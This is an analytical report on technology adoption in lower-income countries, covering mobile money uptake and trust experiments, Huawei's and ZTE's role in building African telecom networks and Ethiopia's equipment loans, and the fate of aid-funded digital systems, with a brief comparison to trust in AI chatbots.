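In 2015, 2.3% of adults in Nigeria had a mobile money account, compared with about a third in Tanzania and Uganda. By then, more than 90% of the Kenyan households in Jack and Suri's survey had one. Nigeria's shortage of agents may explain the gap. Suri reports that Nigeria had about 3,600 agents and almost 5,000 bank branches, while Tanzania had some 45,000 agents and fewer than 600 branches. The Central Bank of Nigeria had allowed only banks and specialised payment firms to offer mobile money, which excluded the phone companies, with their shops, customers and familiar names.

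The central bank later relaxed its rules on agents and on who could enter the market. Storchi reports that registered agents increased from 83,500 in 2018 to 1.3 million in 2022, and that 61% of Nigerian men and 46% of women had an account in 2025. A banknote shortage in early 2023, when the central bank replaced old notes too slowly, must have pushed many people to use mobile money. Payment services such as Paytm also gained customers within months in India after the government withdrew the two highest-value notes in late 2016. When cash is scarce, it is harder to go without mobile money, so people need less confidence in it to try it. If Nigerians had deeply distrusted phone payments, they would hardly have adopted them so quickly.

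M-Pesa's failure in South Africa, an upper-middle-income country, suggests that the product and brand alone don't explain its success in Kenya. Vodacom, a sister company of Safaricom, launched M-Pesa in South Africa in 2010 and gave up in 2016. Most South African adults already had a bank account, so fewer people needed the service. In Kenya, fewer than one adult in five had used a bank account or insurance product in 2006.

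Suri describes how Lal and Sachdev compared five successful mobile money services with five less successful ones, including those in South Africa and Nigeria. They attributed the difference to relations with the regulator, the agent network, and a reliable phone network with a brand that people already trusted. Ten cases are few, and the countries differ in many other ways. One service they classed as less successful, MTN's in Uganda, was growing rapidly by the time Suri wrote, and in 2025 about nine in ten Ugandan adults had a mobile money account. Suri treats all such explanations as hypotheses because nobody has isolated the causes of success.

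### Experiments on trust

Some mobile money agents cheat customers, usually by charging more than the official fee, which customers often don't know. *Misconduct and Reputation under Imperfect Information* (Annan, 2023) cites surveys in which 42% of customers in Nigeria, 33% in Uganda and 3% in Kenya said that an agent had overcharged them.

Annan ran an experiment on misconduct by mobile money agents in 130 rural markets in eastern Ghana. Trained local people first posed as customers and made 663 transactions, and agents overcharged on 22% of them. Customers believed the figure was about 59%, according to *Decreasing Mobile Money Vendor Misconduct through Information Sharing in Ghana*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials. Although about 62% of customers distrusted doing business with agents, 95% used mobile money.

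Overcharging by agents did limit how much customers used mobile money. Annan randomly assigned markets to four groups. Customers learned the official fees for common transactions in 31 markets, received a free number for reporting cheating in 32, got both in 35, and got neither in the rest. The agents knew what their customers had learned. Overcharging fell by an average of 21 percentage points, from 29% in the comparison markets, and the two kinds of information worked best together. Customers' use of mobile money rose by between 10% and 45%, and agents' sales rose by about half.

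Agents in the same markets whom the researchers had not approached also cheated less, by 21 points in Annan's 2023 paper and by 15 in J-PAL's summary. Customers' beliefs about their agents became more accurate too. Annan's explanation is that each agent had gained by cheating even though it lost all of them business, and an honest agent could not prove his honesty to customers who did not know the right price.

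Competition among agents can also reduce misconduct, since a customer who suspects one agent can go to another. In a later experiment in rural Ghana, researchers added one or three new agents to randomly chosen localities, and misconduct halved, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Increasing Mobile Money Competition Improves Services*.

The clearest evidence that use builds trust comes from an experiment in Bangladesh with factory workers who were paid in cash, reported in *Learning to Navigate a New Financial Technology* (Kanz, Breza and Klapper, 2020). The sample was 3,136 workers, according to J-PAL's *Encouraging the Use of Formal Financial Services of Garment Workers*. Some workers were randomly chosen to have their wages paid into a bank or mobile money account. Others received an account but were still paid in cash, and the rest received only cash.

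The study measured trust by asking workers whether they would feel comfortable leaving 1,000 taka, about $12, in an account. At the start, 56% would have left it in a bank and only 38% in mobile money. Among workers whose wages went into an account, that gap almost disappeared. These workers also learned to make transfers themselves, which spared them the illicit fees that agents charge, and their chance of having formal savings more than doubled from 25%. Having an account made much less difference to workers who were still paid in cash and so didn't have to use it every month. They saved little more than before.

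These workers had not chosen the account, so trust cannot have caused them to adopt it. But a reputable employer backed the arrangement, and men, better-educated people, and those who had used financial services before learned the most. The researchers also sent factory workers to agents in different neighbourhoods. The same worker was 15 percentage points less likely to be overcharged where many people had wage accounts, perhaps because agents there could not tell who knew the fees. That comparison was not randomised, and agents there may differ in other ways.

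Batista and Vicente (2021), in *Is Mobile Money Changing Rural Africa?*, tested what it takes to get people to start using mobile money. They introduced it in a random half of 102 villages in southern Mozambique that had no formal financial services. Each village in that half got one trained agent, a play and a public meeting about the service, and a team that registered people individually and let them practise with free electronic money. The alternatives were poor, since bus drivers charged about 20% to carry cash and might not deliver it. In the villages that got mobile money, 76% of the people sampled used it at least once in the first year, and 85% did so over three years.

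*Introducing Mobile Money in Rural Mozambique* (Batista and Vicente, 2017), an earlier paper from the same project, reports that trust and financial literacy rose as well. Every treated village got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show whether the practice money, the play or the agent made the difference. The practice money was the operator's, so a villager could see a transfer arrive without risking her own.

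Pierre Bachas, Paul Gertler, Sean Higgins and Enrique Seira came closer to isolating the effect of checking balances in Mexico, an upper-middle-income country, in *How Debit Cards Enable the Poor to Save More* (2021). The government was already paying cash benefits into poor families' bank accounts and gave them debit cards in stages, so the researchers could compare families who had cards with those still waiting. With a card, a family could check its balance at any cash machine instead of going to the branch. Families checked often at first and less often over time, while their reported trust in the bank rose. They did not start saving more straight away, but after two years they had built up savings worth about 2% of a year's income. The card also made it easier to withdraw money, so some of the increase in savings was not due to trust.

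The Mexican families had held accounts at the same bank for some time without saving much in them. The card didn't make the bank safer, but it let them check for themselves that their money was still there. Ghanaian customers needed more than this because they were losing money to an extra fee that looked like any other. They needed the price list to recognise the overcharge, and the phone number or another nearby agent to do something about it.

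### Fees and taxes

Mobile money customers respond strongly to price. Annan estimates that the total cost of a typical transaction, including overcharging, fell from about 1.7% of its value to 1.1%. If price alone caused the largest increase in use, 45%, then each 1% cut in cost raised use by slightly more than 1%. Some of the increase must have come from greater confidence in the agents, so the response to price was probably smaller.

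Suri reports a cleaner estimate by Economides and Jeziorski, who studied an unexpected fee rise in Tanzania. People cut back more on small and short-distance transfers, for which cash is a better substitute, than on large or long-distance ones. Customers also used their accounts to avoid theft, sometimes keeping money there for less than two hours, and would pay up to 1% of the sum to avoid carrying it as cash for one more kilometre.

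Governments discovered the same thing when they taxed mobile money. In July 2018 Uganda imposed a 1% tax on deposits, transfers, payments and withdrawals. Use dropped within weeks, people protested, and before the end of the year the government cut the tax to 0.5% and limited it to withdrawals. Ghana introduced a 1.5% levy on electronic transfers in May 2022. Annan's figures imply an official fee of about 1%, so the levy was higher than the fee for the service itself. Surveys found that people used mobile money less and split up their transactions. The government lowered the rate to 1% in January 2023 and abolished the levy in April 2025.

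Storchi concludes that governments should not tax mobile money transactions at all, a position that also suits GSMA's members. The evidence from Ghana is more mixed. The levy raised far less than the government had first hoped but beat its revised targets in 2022 and 2023, and the total value of transactions kept rising. But inflation passed 50% at the end of 2022, so the rise in nominal value is a poor measure of how much people were using the service. People in both countries moved some transactions back to cash but did not abandon mobile money, as one would expect if the tax had made it more expensive without making it less trustworthy.

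GSMA's 2025 survey asked people who knew about mobile money but had no account what was stopping them. They could give several reasons, and the table shows four of the reasons Storchi reports for men and women in six countries.

| Country (men / women) | Prefer cash | Don't know how to use it | Safety and trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 31% / 41% | 23% / 32% | 18% / 21% | 24% / 25% |
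| Egypt | 25% / 34% | 15% / 21% | 17% / 21% | 18% / 20% |
| Ethiopia | 48% / 47% | 54% / 60% | 17% / 14% | 20% / 20% |
| India | 37% / 40% | 23% / 28% | 25% / 29% | 25% / 23% |
| Nigeria | 67% / 63% | 22% / 22% | 27% / 22% | 8% / 7% |
| Pakistan | 64% / 76% | 47% / 45% | 35% / 31% | 35% / 25% |

Distrust is an obstacle for between a seventh and a third of these people, a larger share than in Kenya in 2009, though the Kenyan survey asked for reasons in a different way. In every country in this survey, a preference for cash is more common than distrust. Some people may prefer cash because they trust it more, but the survey can't separate the two reasons. In Pakistan, 39% of the women also said that their family did not approve.

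### Which factor decided

Local adaptation did the most to make mobile money succeed, if the term covers more than language. M-Pesa ran on the phones people already owned, let them send money they were already paying bus drivers to carry, and had agents in the shops where they already bought groceries. Mobile money struggled where one of these conditions was missing, as in Nigeria, which lacked agents, and South Africa, which lacked the unmet need. Price was the next most important factor. M-Pesa was cheap enough compared with the bus fare for Kenyans to try it, and price has since affected how much people use mobile money more than whether they have an account.

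Audits and safety certificates mattered to regulators but hardly at all to customers, who judged safety by whether their own money arrived. For most of them, it did. GSMA describes its certification scheme for providers as a mark of quality for consumers, but the scheme began in 2018, years after M-Pesa had become popular in Kenya. Fraud remains common. Storchi cites earlier GSMA research in which identity fraud topped the list of schemes at 90%, with fraud by insiders at 87%. More than a quarter of providers say that fraud by consumers and agents does the most financial harm to customers. Even so, the number of accounts in monthly use grew by 15% in 2025.

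It is harder to tell whether the vendor's home country affected trust, because most people saw only a local name. Britain's Vodafone held a large stake in Safaricom and helped to develop M-Pesa, and the service ran on servers abroad until 2015. Jack and Suri's surveys had no question about whether customers minded this, and nothing in them suggests that they did. Governments have been much more concerned about who supplied their telecom equipment.

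There is less evidence about firms. A survey of businesses in two Mozambican cities, described by Suri, found that technical problems and a lack of trust and knowledge discouraged owners from using mobile payments. Merchant payments were the fastest-growing use of mobile money in 2025, rising 42% to $155 billion, nearly two decades after M-Pesa's launch. A shopkeeper who accepts mobile money needs customers who pay with it, so firms had reason to wait until individuals had adopted it.

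### What AI lacks

Several things that helped mobile money have no real equivalent in AI. The price list in Annan's experiment worked because every transaction has one correct fee, so anyone who can read the list can spot an overcharge. No comparable list exists for checking advice on a child's fever. Redress is also difficult because people must know that an answer was wrong before they can complain about it. A phone company can refund a misdirected $20, but nobody keeps a pool of money in a bank to compensate people harmed by bad advice.

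Chatbots also lack the local agents that mobile money has. An agent lives near his customers, earns a commission on each transaction and loses it if they go elsewhere. He can also explain the service to someone who cannot read the menu. A chatbot's maker may never hear from a dissatisfied user in Malawi and would barely notice losing her. Kenya's central bank could audit Safaricom and threaten to shut M-Pesa down, but it has no comparable power over an AI company in California or Hangzhou.

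Insurance may be a better comparison for AI than mobile money. *Institutionally Contingent Technology Adoption Hierarchies* (2026), a conceptual paper, suggests that services with an immediate exchange need less trust than those whose benefits come later. It cites a study of digital insurance in Ghana in which trust predicted people's attitudes better than usefulness did. A policyholder pays now and finds out only after a disaster whether the insurer keeps its word. Similarly, a farmer who follows a chatbot's planting advice may wait a season to learn whether it was good.

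People can still try AI cheaply, and many pay only for data. They can begin with questions whose answers they already know, much as a Mozambican villager began with practice money. But they learn little from such a test. If a transfer of $1 arrives, a transfer of $50 will almost certainly arrive too, because the system handles both the same way. A chatbot that correctly names the capital of Mozambique may still be wrong about the dose of a medicine.

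## How did lower-income countries choose who built their telecom networks?

Safaricom provides M-Pesa but buys the equipment behind it from other companies. Its biggest supplier is Huawei, a Chinese company that also manages software for M-Pesa, as Tugendhat reported in *How Huawei Succeeds in Africa* (2020). He interviewed 41 engineers, managers, officials and academics for a study of Kenya and Nigeria in 2018. Phone users have no say in these purchases and rarely know about them. The network operator chooses the equipment, and where the state owns the operator, the government effectively chooses.

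### What an operator buys

The radio equipment on a mast exchanges signals with phones. Cables or microwave links join the masts to the core network, a set of computers that identifies subscribers, connects their calls and data, and records what to bill them. Operators also pay for installation, software updates, spare parts and repairs. The World Bank's *Diagnosing Corruption in Ethiopia* explained in 2012 that most of the specialised equipment comes from a few large international companies, while contractors dig the trenches and pour the foundations.

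The first supplier has an advantage when the network needs an upgrade. Its new radio units can usually share antennas, cabinets and software with the old ones, and the operator's engineers already know the system. A rival must connect its equipment to the first supplier's or pay to replace it. IDE-JETRO's *China in Africa*, an older study from a Japanese government institute, describes how Chinese companies won first contracts with low prices and cheaper engineers, then used those networks to win the upgrades.

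Maintenance contracts can tie an operator to a supplier even more closely. When profits fell around 2008, operators began to pay equipment makers to run and repair their networks under contracts of two or three years, known as managed services. Tugendhat found that the company with this contract usually recommends replacing its competitors' equipment with its own. The operator also trains fewer engineers who could judge that advice. Ericsson, the Swedish equipment maker, won the first such contract in Nigeria in 2008. Ten years later, Huawei ran the networks of both MTN and Airtel there, and it repaired Ericsson's radio equipment as well as its own.

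Operators protect themselves by buying from several companies. All seven main Kenyan and Nigerian operators that Tugendhat lists had at least two suppliers. An MTN manager estimated that 55% of the company's Nigerian revenue came from customers on Huawei equipment, 25% from those on equipment made by ZTE, another Chinese company, and 20% from those on Ericsson's. Suppliers know that an operator with this mix can give a region to a different supplier without rebuilding the whole network.

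### How much of Africa's network did Huawei build?

Huawei began operating in Kenya in 1998, and by 2014 Africa provided 15% of its worldwide sales, according to *Do Huawei's training Programs and Centers Transfer Skills to Africa?* from the South African Institute of International Affairs. By 2018 Huawei was the world's largest telecom equipment maker, with 28% of the industry's global revenue, compared with 17% for Nokia and 13% for Ericsson.

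Journalists often write that Huawei built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks. The figure seems to come from Amy Mackinnon's March 2019 article in *Foreign Policy*, which attributed it to Cobus van Staden, a researcher at a South African institute. 256 Business News summarised the article within days in *Chinese telecom solutions suit African pockets*. The figure doesn't seem to be based on any published count of masts, contracts or customers.

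The claim that Huawei built 70% of Africa's 4G networks changed as people repeated it. *Fear Won't Stop China's Digital Silk Road*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, said in 2019 that Huawei had "reportedly" built that share. WeeTracker's *Madagascar's New Commercial 5G Was Built By Ericsson, Not Huawei* (2020) applied the same percentage to 5G, while noting that no statistics confirmed it. TechCabal's *Should Africa be worried about Chinese tech dominance* (2022) said Huawei's subsidiaries owned up to 70% of the networks, although operators own them. Semafor's *China's Digital Silk Road tightens grip on Africa* was still using the original version in May 2026.

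The 70% figure is believable as a rough share of networks that contain Huawei equipment, but it may well be too high as a share of the equipment itself. Six of the seven operators in Tugendhat's lists, or 86%, used some Huawei equipment. At MTN Nigeria, though, Huawei's equipment carried only 55% of revenue.

### Price, credit and service

Nearly everyone who has studied Huawei's rise mentions low prices. Contract prices are mostly confidential, so the evidence comes from interviews, rivals' complaints and a few leaked or disputed deals. Good Authority's *How Huawei could survive Trump* says Chinese state support let Huawei enter African markets at subsidised prices.

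Chinese state banks also lent buyers the money. According to E-International Relations' *China's Telecommunications Boom in Africa*, they can lend directly to the foreign customer or provide credit through the Chinese exporter, which collects the repayments. China Development Bank gave Huawei credit lines of $10 billion in 2004 and $20 billion in 2009 to support sales around the world. In 2005 an employee of the French-American rival Alcatel-Lucent told an interviewer that "if we die, it will be at the hands of China Development Bank".

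Africa received much less. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found 47 loan-backed projects with Huawei contracts there between 2000 and 2017, worth nearly $3.4 billion in total, according to Good Authority. The Export-Import Bank of China financed 45 of them. Together they made up just over 2% of Chinese lending to the continent.

Loans cannot be the whole explanation, because ZTE's projects received more than Huawei's and ZTE did worse. Tugendhat reports that China Eximbank had lent about $3.9 billion for ZTE's projects in 16 African countries since 2000 and about $2.9 billion for Huawei's in 22 countries since 2004. Yet ZTE was barely visible in Kenya by 2018, and its Lagos office had about a dozen staff, compared with nearly 300 at Huawei's. Buyers of Chinese equipment also sometimes borrowed from non-Chinese banks. In 2006 the Dutch bank ABN AMRO provided half of an $87 million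 loan to Angola for ZTE equipment, according to *CITIC Bank provides $43.5 million loan for acquisition of telecommunications equipment* by AidData, a US research group that tracks Chinese lending.

Chinese suppliers also benefited because, according to 256 Business News, Chinese state banks approved loans faster and with fewer conditions than international lenders. During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Huawei sent in staff to keep networks running while employees of other foreign suppliers were leaving.

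Huawei's training programmes seem to have helped its sales more than its trainees' countries. The company had eight training centres in Africa, and staff at the Nairobi centre estimated that its four lecturers taught about 1,000 people in 2017. Huawei paid part of the cost of retraining technicians who already held certificates from Cisco, an American rival in office networks. When these technicians pitched for work, Huawei sent one of its own engineers to help, which Cisco did not do. A laboratory that Huawei opened at a Nairobi university closed after little more than a year, and the company never built the innovation centre it announced in Lagos. *Connection issues* (Tugendhat, 2021) found no significant opportunity for learning that could help Kenya or Nigeria build an industry of their own. *How Huawei's Localization in North Africa Delivered Mixed Returns* (El Kadi, 2022) found much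 the same in Algeria and Egypt, where both governments pressed for local manufacturing and technology transfer, but Huawei improved its image without passing on much capacity.

Political ties are harder to measure. An Ericsson engineer in Kenya told Tugendhat that Huawei's charitable programmes had earned it some of the strongest government relations in the industry. In 2019, Huawei trained 1,000 Nigerian civil servants. Safaricom, which the Kenyan state partly owns, bought Huawei's street cameras for Nairobi and Mombasa. Iginio Gagliardone, a scholar of media in Africa, argues in *China, Africa, and the Future of the Internet* (2019) that Chinese companies and banks mostly helped governments do what they already wanted. That would explain why the same suppliers worked for competing private operators in Kenya and a state monopoly in Ethiopia.

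### Ethiopia's Chinese loans

In 2006 Ethiopia's state telecom monopoly, now called Ethio Telecom, signed a deal worth up to $1.5 billion with a supplier that would lend the money, deliver the equipment and install it. The World Bank analysed the agreement without naming the supplier, which HumanIPO identified as ZTE. The 13-year loan was interest-free for the first three years. In exchange, the monopoly agreed to buy all its telecom equipment from ZTE for three years.

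The monopoly had weak protection against high prices. ZTE submitted a proposal and a price for each of nine equipment packages, and the monopoly had 30 days after signing to object if prices "far exceed reasonable industry prices". Without competing bids, the monopoly had little to compare ZTE's prices with. The World Bank found no sign of a formal tender. The monopoly said it had invited eight suppliers on equal terms, which others disputed.

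Most of the people the World Bank's researchers consulted thought the sector carried a very high risk of corruption. A minority defended officials who bypassed the purchasing rules, arguing that the procedure took so long that equipment could be obsolete on arrival. The researchers did not claim that anyone had taken a bribe over the ZTE deal, but they recorded an allegation that an unnamed supplier asked $12 million for a direct sale, came down to $9 million, and then bid about $2 million for the same work in an open tender.

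Political ties may have eased the deal. In August 2006 ZTE reported that Prime Minister Meles Zenawi had visited its headquarters in Shenzhen, but the visit is weak evidence of why the government signed. The government's wish to keep control is better documented. It had shut down text messaging after the disputed 2005 election, and borrowing from a supplier let it expand the network without admitting private operators. The Economist's *Out of reach* gave the same explanation for a second Chinese deal in 2013. About a quarter of Ethiopians had a mobile phone at that time, compared with an average of 70% elsewhere in Africa.

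Huawei and ZTE each took half of that $1.6 billion deal. Ethiopia later asked Ericsson for an offer covering part of ZTE's share, so here Chinese credit can be compared with a commercial alternative. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $800 million export seller's credit to ZTE* gives both sets of terms. ZTE's interest rate was 1.5 percentage points above LIBOR, a benchmark for lending between banks, which came to 1.988% at signing. The table shows the cost of each $100 million borrowed, assuming equal yearly repayments of principal, constant interest rates, and no delay before the first instalment to Ericsson.

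| | ZTE's credit, 2013 | Ericsson's first offer, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 1.988% | 7.5% |
| Length of loan | 13 years | 10 years |
| Years before repayment of principal starts | 3 | 0 (assumed) |
| Payment in the first year | $2.0 million | $17.5 million |
| Total interest | $16.9 million | $41.3 million |

Money due later costs less than money due now, so a fair comparison converts each loan's payments into today's value. If an ordinary lender charged Ethiopia 7.5% interest, Ericsson's payments are worth exactly $100 million, whatever delay it allowed, and ZTE's are worth about $67 million. ZTE could therefore have charged 49% more than Ericsson for the same equipment without costing Ethiopia more. With a margin that large, a buyer who looks only at the yearly payment may not notice an inflated price.

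The advantage shrank as interest rates rose. If ZTE's rate had averaged 4.5% over the life of the loan, it could have charged only about 22% more. In December 2014, a smaller loan with a similar floating rate replaced the original. By September 2024, Ethiopia's government recorded the new loan's rate as 7.26%, according to AidData's *ZTE provides $300 million, China Eximbank-backed supplier's credit*. By then, Ethio Telecom had also negotiated more time to repay both ZTE and Huawei.

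Ethiopia replaced the original loan because of a dispute over the cost of switching equipment. ZTE refused to replace the old network in the capital, Addis Ababa, unless it received another $150 million, nearly a fifth of its contract. The government cancelled the agreement in April 2014 and approached Ericsson and Nokia, but Nokia did not respond. When ZTE learned of the talks, it offered to do the extra work for the original price. Ericsson still got four of the six disputed regions, even though its interest rate remained higher after negotiation. ZTE kept the other two.

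Ethiopian Business Review's *The Two Musketeers* recounts that Alemayehu Geda, an economist at Addis Ababa University, had warned that China would have a monopoly on spare parts and after-sales service for years. Even so, a government in this position had some bargaining power, as the 2014 dispute showed. Ethiopia accepted more expensive credit to bring in a second supplier, and the first one dropped its extra charge almost at once. It was harder for Ethiopia to escape its debts than to reduce its dependence on one supplier. Zimbabwe's debts have also been hard to escape. Huawei finished a project for the state operator TelOne in 2019, but AidData's schedule has repayments to China Eximbank running to 2037, when much of the equipment will be out of date.

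### Did security fears change what buyers did?

On 26 January 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported that the African Union had been sending its data to China without knowing it. China had paid for the organisation's $200 million headquarters in Addis Ababa, which opened in 2012. In January 2017 its computer staff noticed that the servers were busiest between midnight and 2 a.m., when the offices were empty. They found that the servers were copying internal data to others in Shanghai, according to a passage quoted in *China bugged the African Union headquarters between 2012-2017* (Opalo 2018). The copying had gone on for five years. *Le Monde* also reported hidden microphones in desks and walls.

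The evidence for this came from anonymous African Union sources. China's ambassador called the report "absurd" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2018), and the African Union also dismissed it, according to a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post. Ethiopia's prime minister said he did not believe it and that there was nothing to spy on. These denials are weak evidence, because African leaders had good reason not to embarrass a major lender during a summit in the building it had given them. The African Union's precautions are stronger evidence. It inspected the building and changed its servers, according to De Tomas Colatin's *African Union headquarters hack (2018)*, which it would probably not have done if it believed nothing had happened.

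Huawei's role in the affair is much less clear. New America's *What's the Deal with Huawei and This African Union Headquarters Hack?* (2019) notes that Huawei supplied most of the computer systems and the Chinese government paid for them, which made the company an obvious suspect. But data can also leak through a stolen password or a dishonest administrator, whoever made the servers. In December 2020 Reuters reported that suspected Chinese hackers had taken footage from the headquarters' security cameras, so replacing the servers had not ended the problem.

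Some African diplomats did not consider Chinese spying worse than anyone else's. One told reporters that at least the Chinese had "never colonized us", according to The China Project's *China denies report of bugging African Union building* (2018). The remark is about whether a foreign power means well, and former colonial powers are at a disadvantage there. In May 2019 the African Union Commission signed an agreement with Huawei to cooperate on broadband, cloud computing and AI.

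The United States was by then trying to persuade other governments to stop buying from Huawei. In May 2019 it restricted American companies' sales to Huawei, and in 2020 it formed a coalition called the Clean Network. TechCabal (2021) reports that over a dozen European countries had decided against using Huawei by the end of 2020, but African governments had not, because they put connectivity first. It also reports that when American officials objected to Huawei's role in Kenya's 5G network, Safaricom kept Huawei and added Nokia. Buying from both gave Safaricom some protection if American sanctions cut off Huawei's supplies, whether or not it was worried about spying.

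European operators could pay Ericsson or Nokia to replace Huawei, although they complained about the price. A 2019 essay from the Center for Global Development argued that African countries could not, because only Chinese companies sold phones and networks at prices the continent could afford. That claim is too strong, since Ericsson built Madagascar's first commercial 5G network in 2020. Still, the US government was asking poorer countries to give up a supplier without offering them an affordable replacement. CSIS made a similar point at the time when it urged Western governments to give their companies incentives to take more risk in such markets.

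India is the main lower-income country that turned away from Chinese suppliers. It left Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G trials in 2021, a year after Chinese and Indian soldiers killed one another on the border. India had its own dispute with China, and its large market attracted Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung on good terms.

### Ethiopia's 2021 licence

Ethiopia ended its telecom monopoly in 2021 by auctioning a licence to run a second network. It was the country's first competitively tendered telecom licence, according to the International Finance Corporation (IFC, 2022), the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, which advised on the sale. A group led by Safaricom bid $850 million. Its other members were the Japanese trading company Sumitomo, Safaricom's sister company Vodacom and a British government investment fund. MTN bid $600 million, backed by the Silk Road Fund, a Chinese state investor.

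The US International Development Finance Corporation had agreed to consider lending the Safaricom group up to $500 million. None of the money could be spent on Chinese equipment, according to *Vodafone et al win Ethiopia licence, but it's not over yet*, a trade press report that cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Commentators therefore described Ethiopia's auction as a contest between Washington and Beijing. Nyabiage reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Ethiopian officials rejected the idea of a "proxy war". The $250 million difference between the bids is enough to explain the result.

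The American loan was also not guaranteed. The lender told Capacity (*Safaricom granted Ethiopian licence but is its funding in doubt?*, 2021) that its board's approval did not oblige it to go ahead, and that it would take account of the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, over which the United States had already imposed sanctions. IFC later proposed its own loan for the network (*Safaricom Ethiopia Debt II*).

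Later that year Brook Taye, an adviser at Ethiopia's finance ministry, said that the Safaricom group had just signed a contract with Huawei to build network infrastructure, according to TechCentral. This would not have broken the American condition, which covered only what the loan paid for. The proposed $500 million loan could have gone towards the licence fee, which was larger than the whole loan. TechCentral had reported when the group won the licence that it planned to invest $8.5 billion over ten years, including the fee. The loan would have covered about 6% of that, leaving the group other money to pay Huawei. To keep Chinese equipment out, a lender would have had to set rules for the entire network, and the group might then have looked for the money elsewhere.

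Habit probably mattered too. Vodafone, the British company behind Vodacom and Safaricom, had long been a committed Huawei customer. Ethio Telecom, Ethiopia's former monopoly, launched a mobile money service that Huawei had developed and expanded its 4G network in the south-west with Ericsson. Both of Ethiopia's operators were therefore using Huawei, although Safaricom had American political backing and Ethio Telecom had borrowed from China.

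### How the four factors compare

Cost, including the terms of credit, decided most of these purchases. A ministry that cannot raise $800 million compares yearly payments before it compares equipment, and Ericsson's opening offer was almost nine times as expensive in the first year. Private operators such as Safaricom could borrow elsewhere, so they had more reason to care about the price of the equipment and the quality of the service. ZTE's weaker record, despite its larger loans, suggests that service mattered to them.

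The second factor was how well suppliers adapted their equipment to local conditions. For example, in 2017 Huawei launched RuralStar, a small, cheap mast for places with too few people to justify a full-size tower. Ghana agreed in 2020 to finance more than 2,000 of them to serve 3.4 million people, according to Tech Labari's *How Huawei Slowly Built A Strong Foundation in Africa's Technology Ecosystem*. That is an average of fewer than 1,700 people per mast.

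A vendor's home country mattered mainly because of the financing that came with it. Chinese vendors offered access to Chinese credit, which attracted many governments that American officials had hoped would avoid them because they were Chinese. The exceptions were governments, such as India's, that had their own dispute with Beijing.

Demonstrated safety had the least influence, although unusually good evidence was available. Britain had set up a centre, paid for by Huawei and overseen by British security officials, to examine the company's equipment and software. In 2019 its oversight board reported serious defects in Huawei's software engineering, though the officials did not attribute the defects to the Chinese state. No African operator is known to have changed supplier as a result. Operators judged equipment by whether calls went through, which they learned within minutes. They had much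 less reason to worry about eavesdropping, because the people most likely to suffer from it were diplomats, journalists and opposition politicians, who did not sign the contracts.

The credit that drew many governments to Huawei and ZTE is now harder to get. China's lending to African governments has declined and shifted towards smaller projects, including digital ones (Foster, Islam and colleagues, 2026, *China's infrastructure finance in Africa*). Chinese loans for telecoms and related technology in Africa were still worth $568 million in 2020 (Cisse, *Chinese Telecommunications Companies in Africa*). If cheap loans were the main attraction, Huawei should lose ground as lending falls, but it already has equipment in most of the networks that will need upgrading.

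## Why did some aid-funded digital systems last while others were abandoned?

Ethiopia's government had to repay the loans that built its phone network, so it had a reason to bargain. A ministry that receives software from a foreign aid agency owes nothing at first, and the agency often decides what to build. Aid agencies have paid for many such systems in clinics, schools and land offices in lower-income countries. Most of those that researchers have studied fell short of their goals, and many were abandoned soon after the funding ended. A few became so routine that ministries could hardly work without them.

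### From grant to handover

These systems usually start with a donor's goal, such as treating more people with HIV. The donor gives a charity, university or contractor a grant for a few years. The grantee hires programmers, sets up servers and tries the software in a handful of districts, where the grant also covers things that ordinary clinics lack, like training days, phone credit and a technician who answers calls. When the grant ends, the health ministry is supposed to take over and has to find money for servers, updates and salaries. If it can't, and no other donor steps in, clinic staff go back to paper.

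Cost helps explain why pilots so rarely grow. Suppose a pilot costs $200,000 a year in 20 clinics, or $10,000 per clinic. At that rate, a ministry with 3,000 clinics would need $30 million a year. Even at a tenth of that cost per clinic, it would need $3 million a year for software it may never have asked for.

*eGovernment in Africa* (Heeks, 2003) describes a cost problem that grants hide. Around 2000, average public-sector wages in Africa were a tenth of Western ones or less, while computing cost two to three times as much. If a system costs a Western office 100 and saves it 150 in clerks' pay, it would cost an African ministry 200 to 300 and save about 15. A ministry spending its own money would refuse to buy it, but one given the system discovers the problem when the grant ends. Equipment has become much cheaper since then, though low wages still weaken the case for automating clerical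 work.

About 23 of the 36 phone-based health projects in Uganda in 2008 and 2009 never got past the pilot stage, according to Fei Huang, Sean Blaschke and Henry Lucas. In January 2012 the health ministry halted all new digital health projects that it had not approved, James Zere reported for the Ugandan health-rights group CEHURD. *A mixed methods approach to prioritizing components of Uganda's eHealth environment* attributes the halt to a largely uncoordinated mass of pilots and lists a national policy acceptable to all parties as one condition for lifting it.

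In ICTworks' *A Ugandan mHealth Moratorium Is a Good Thing*, a technology specialist at UNICEF's Uganda office welcomed the government's halt to mobile health projects and told large aid agencies to stop budgeting for software platforms under their own brands. One reader replied that more central government control might weaken the people working on health projects locally. ICTworks later reported that the government had announced another moratorium, which suggests the first did not solve the problem.

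### What the World Bank found in its own projects

The World Bank has the longest record of funding such projects. *Capturing Technology for Development* (2011), by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, examined $4.2 billion of support for information and communication technology between 2003 and 2010. About 60% of the work succeeded across the Bank's four priorities, according to ICTworks, but only 30% of the projects that aimed to bring technology directly to poor and underserved people met their objectives.

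The evaluators thought the Bank had done most good by helping governments reform their telecom rules and by investing in private mobile companies, including in some of the poorest countries. Unlike a donated computer centre, a phone company with paying customers doesn't need another grant. Targeted projects were for people who could not pay enough for companies to serve them, so nobody was likely to replace the Bank's money when it ran out.

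The 30% figure is a poor measure of whether the projects did any good. Evaluators compared results with each project's own objectives, which favours projects with modest targets. A post on the World Bank's research blog also questioned how they reached their judgements. The evaluators noted that competition and access had grown faster in countries the Bank supported, but governments that asked for help may already have been keener on reform.

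### The design-reality gap

Heeks had found even worse results among African governments' computer projects. Of eleven he examined for earlier work, two were total failures, which staff abandoned immediately or never used, and nine were partial failures, which missed major goals or seriously harmed some of the people involved. *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014) quotes his 2003 estimate for developing countries as a whole: 35% total failures, 50% partial failures and 15% successes. These figures are over twenty years old and rest on published case studies, which are not a random sample. Heeks admitted the evidence was weak, although all of it pointed the same way.

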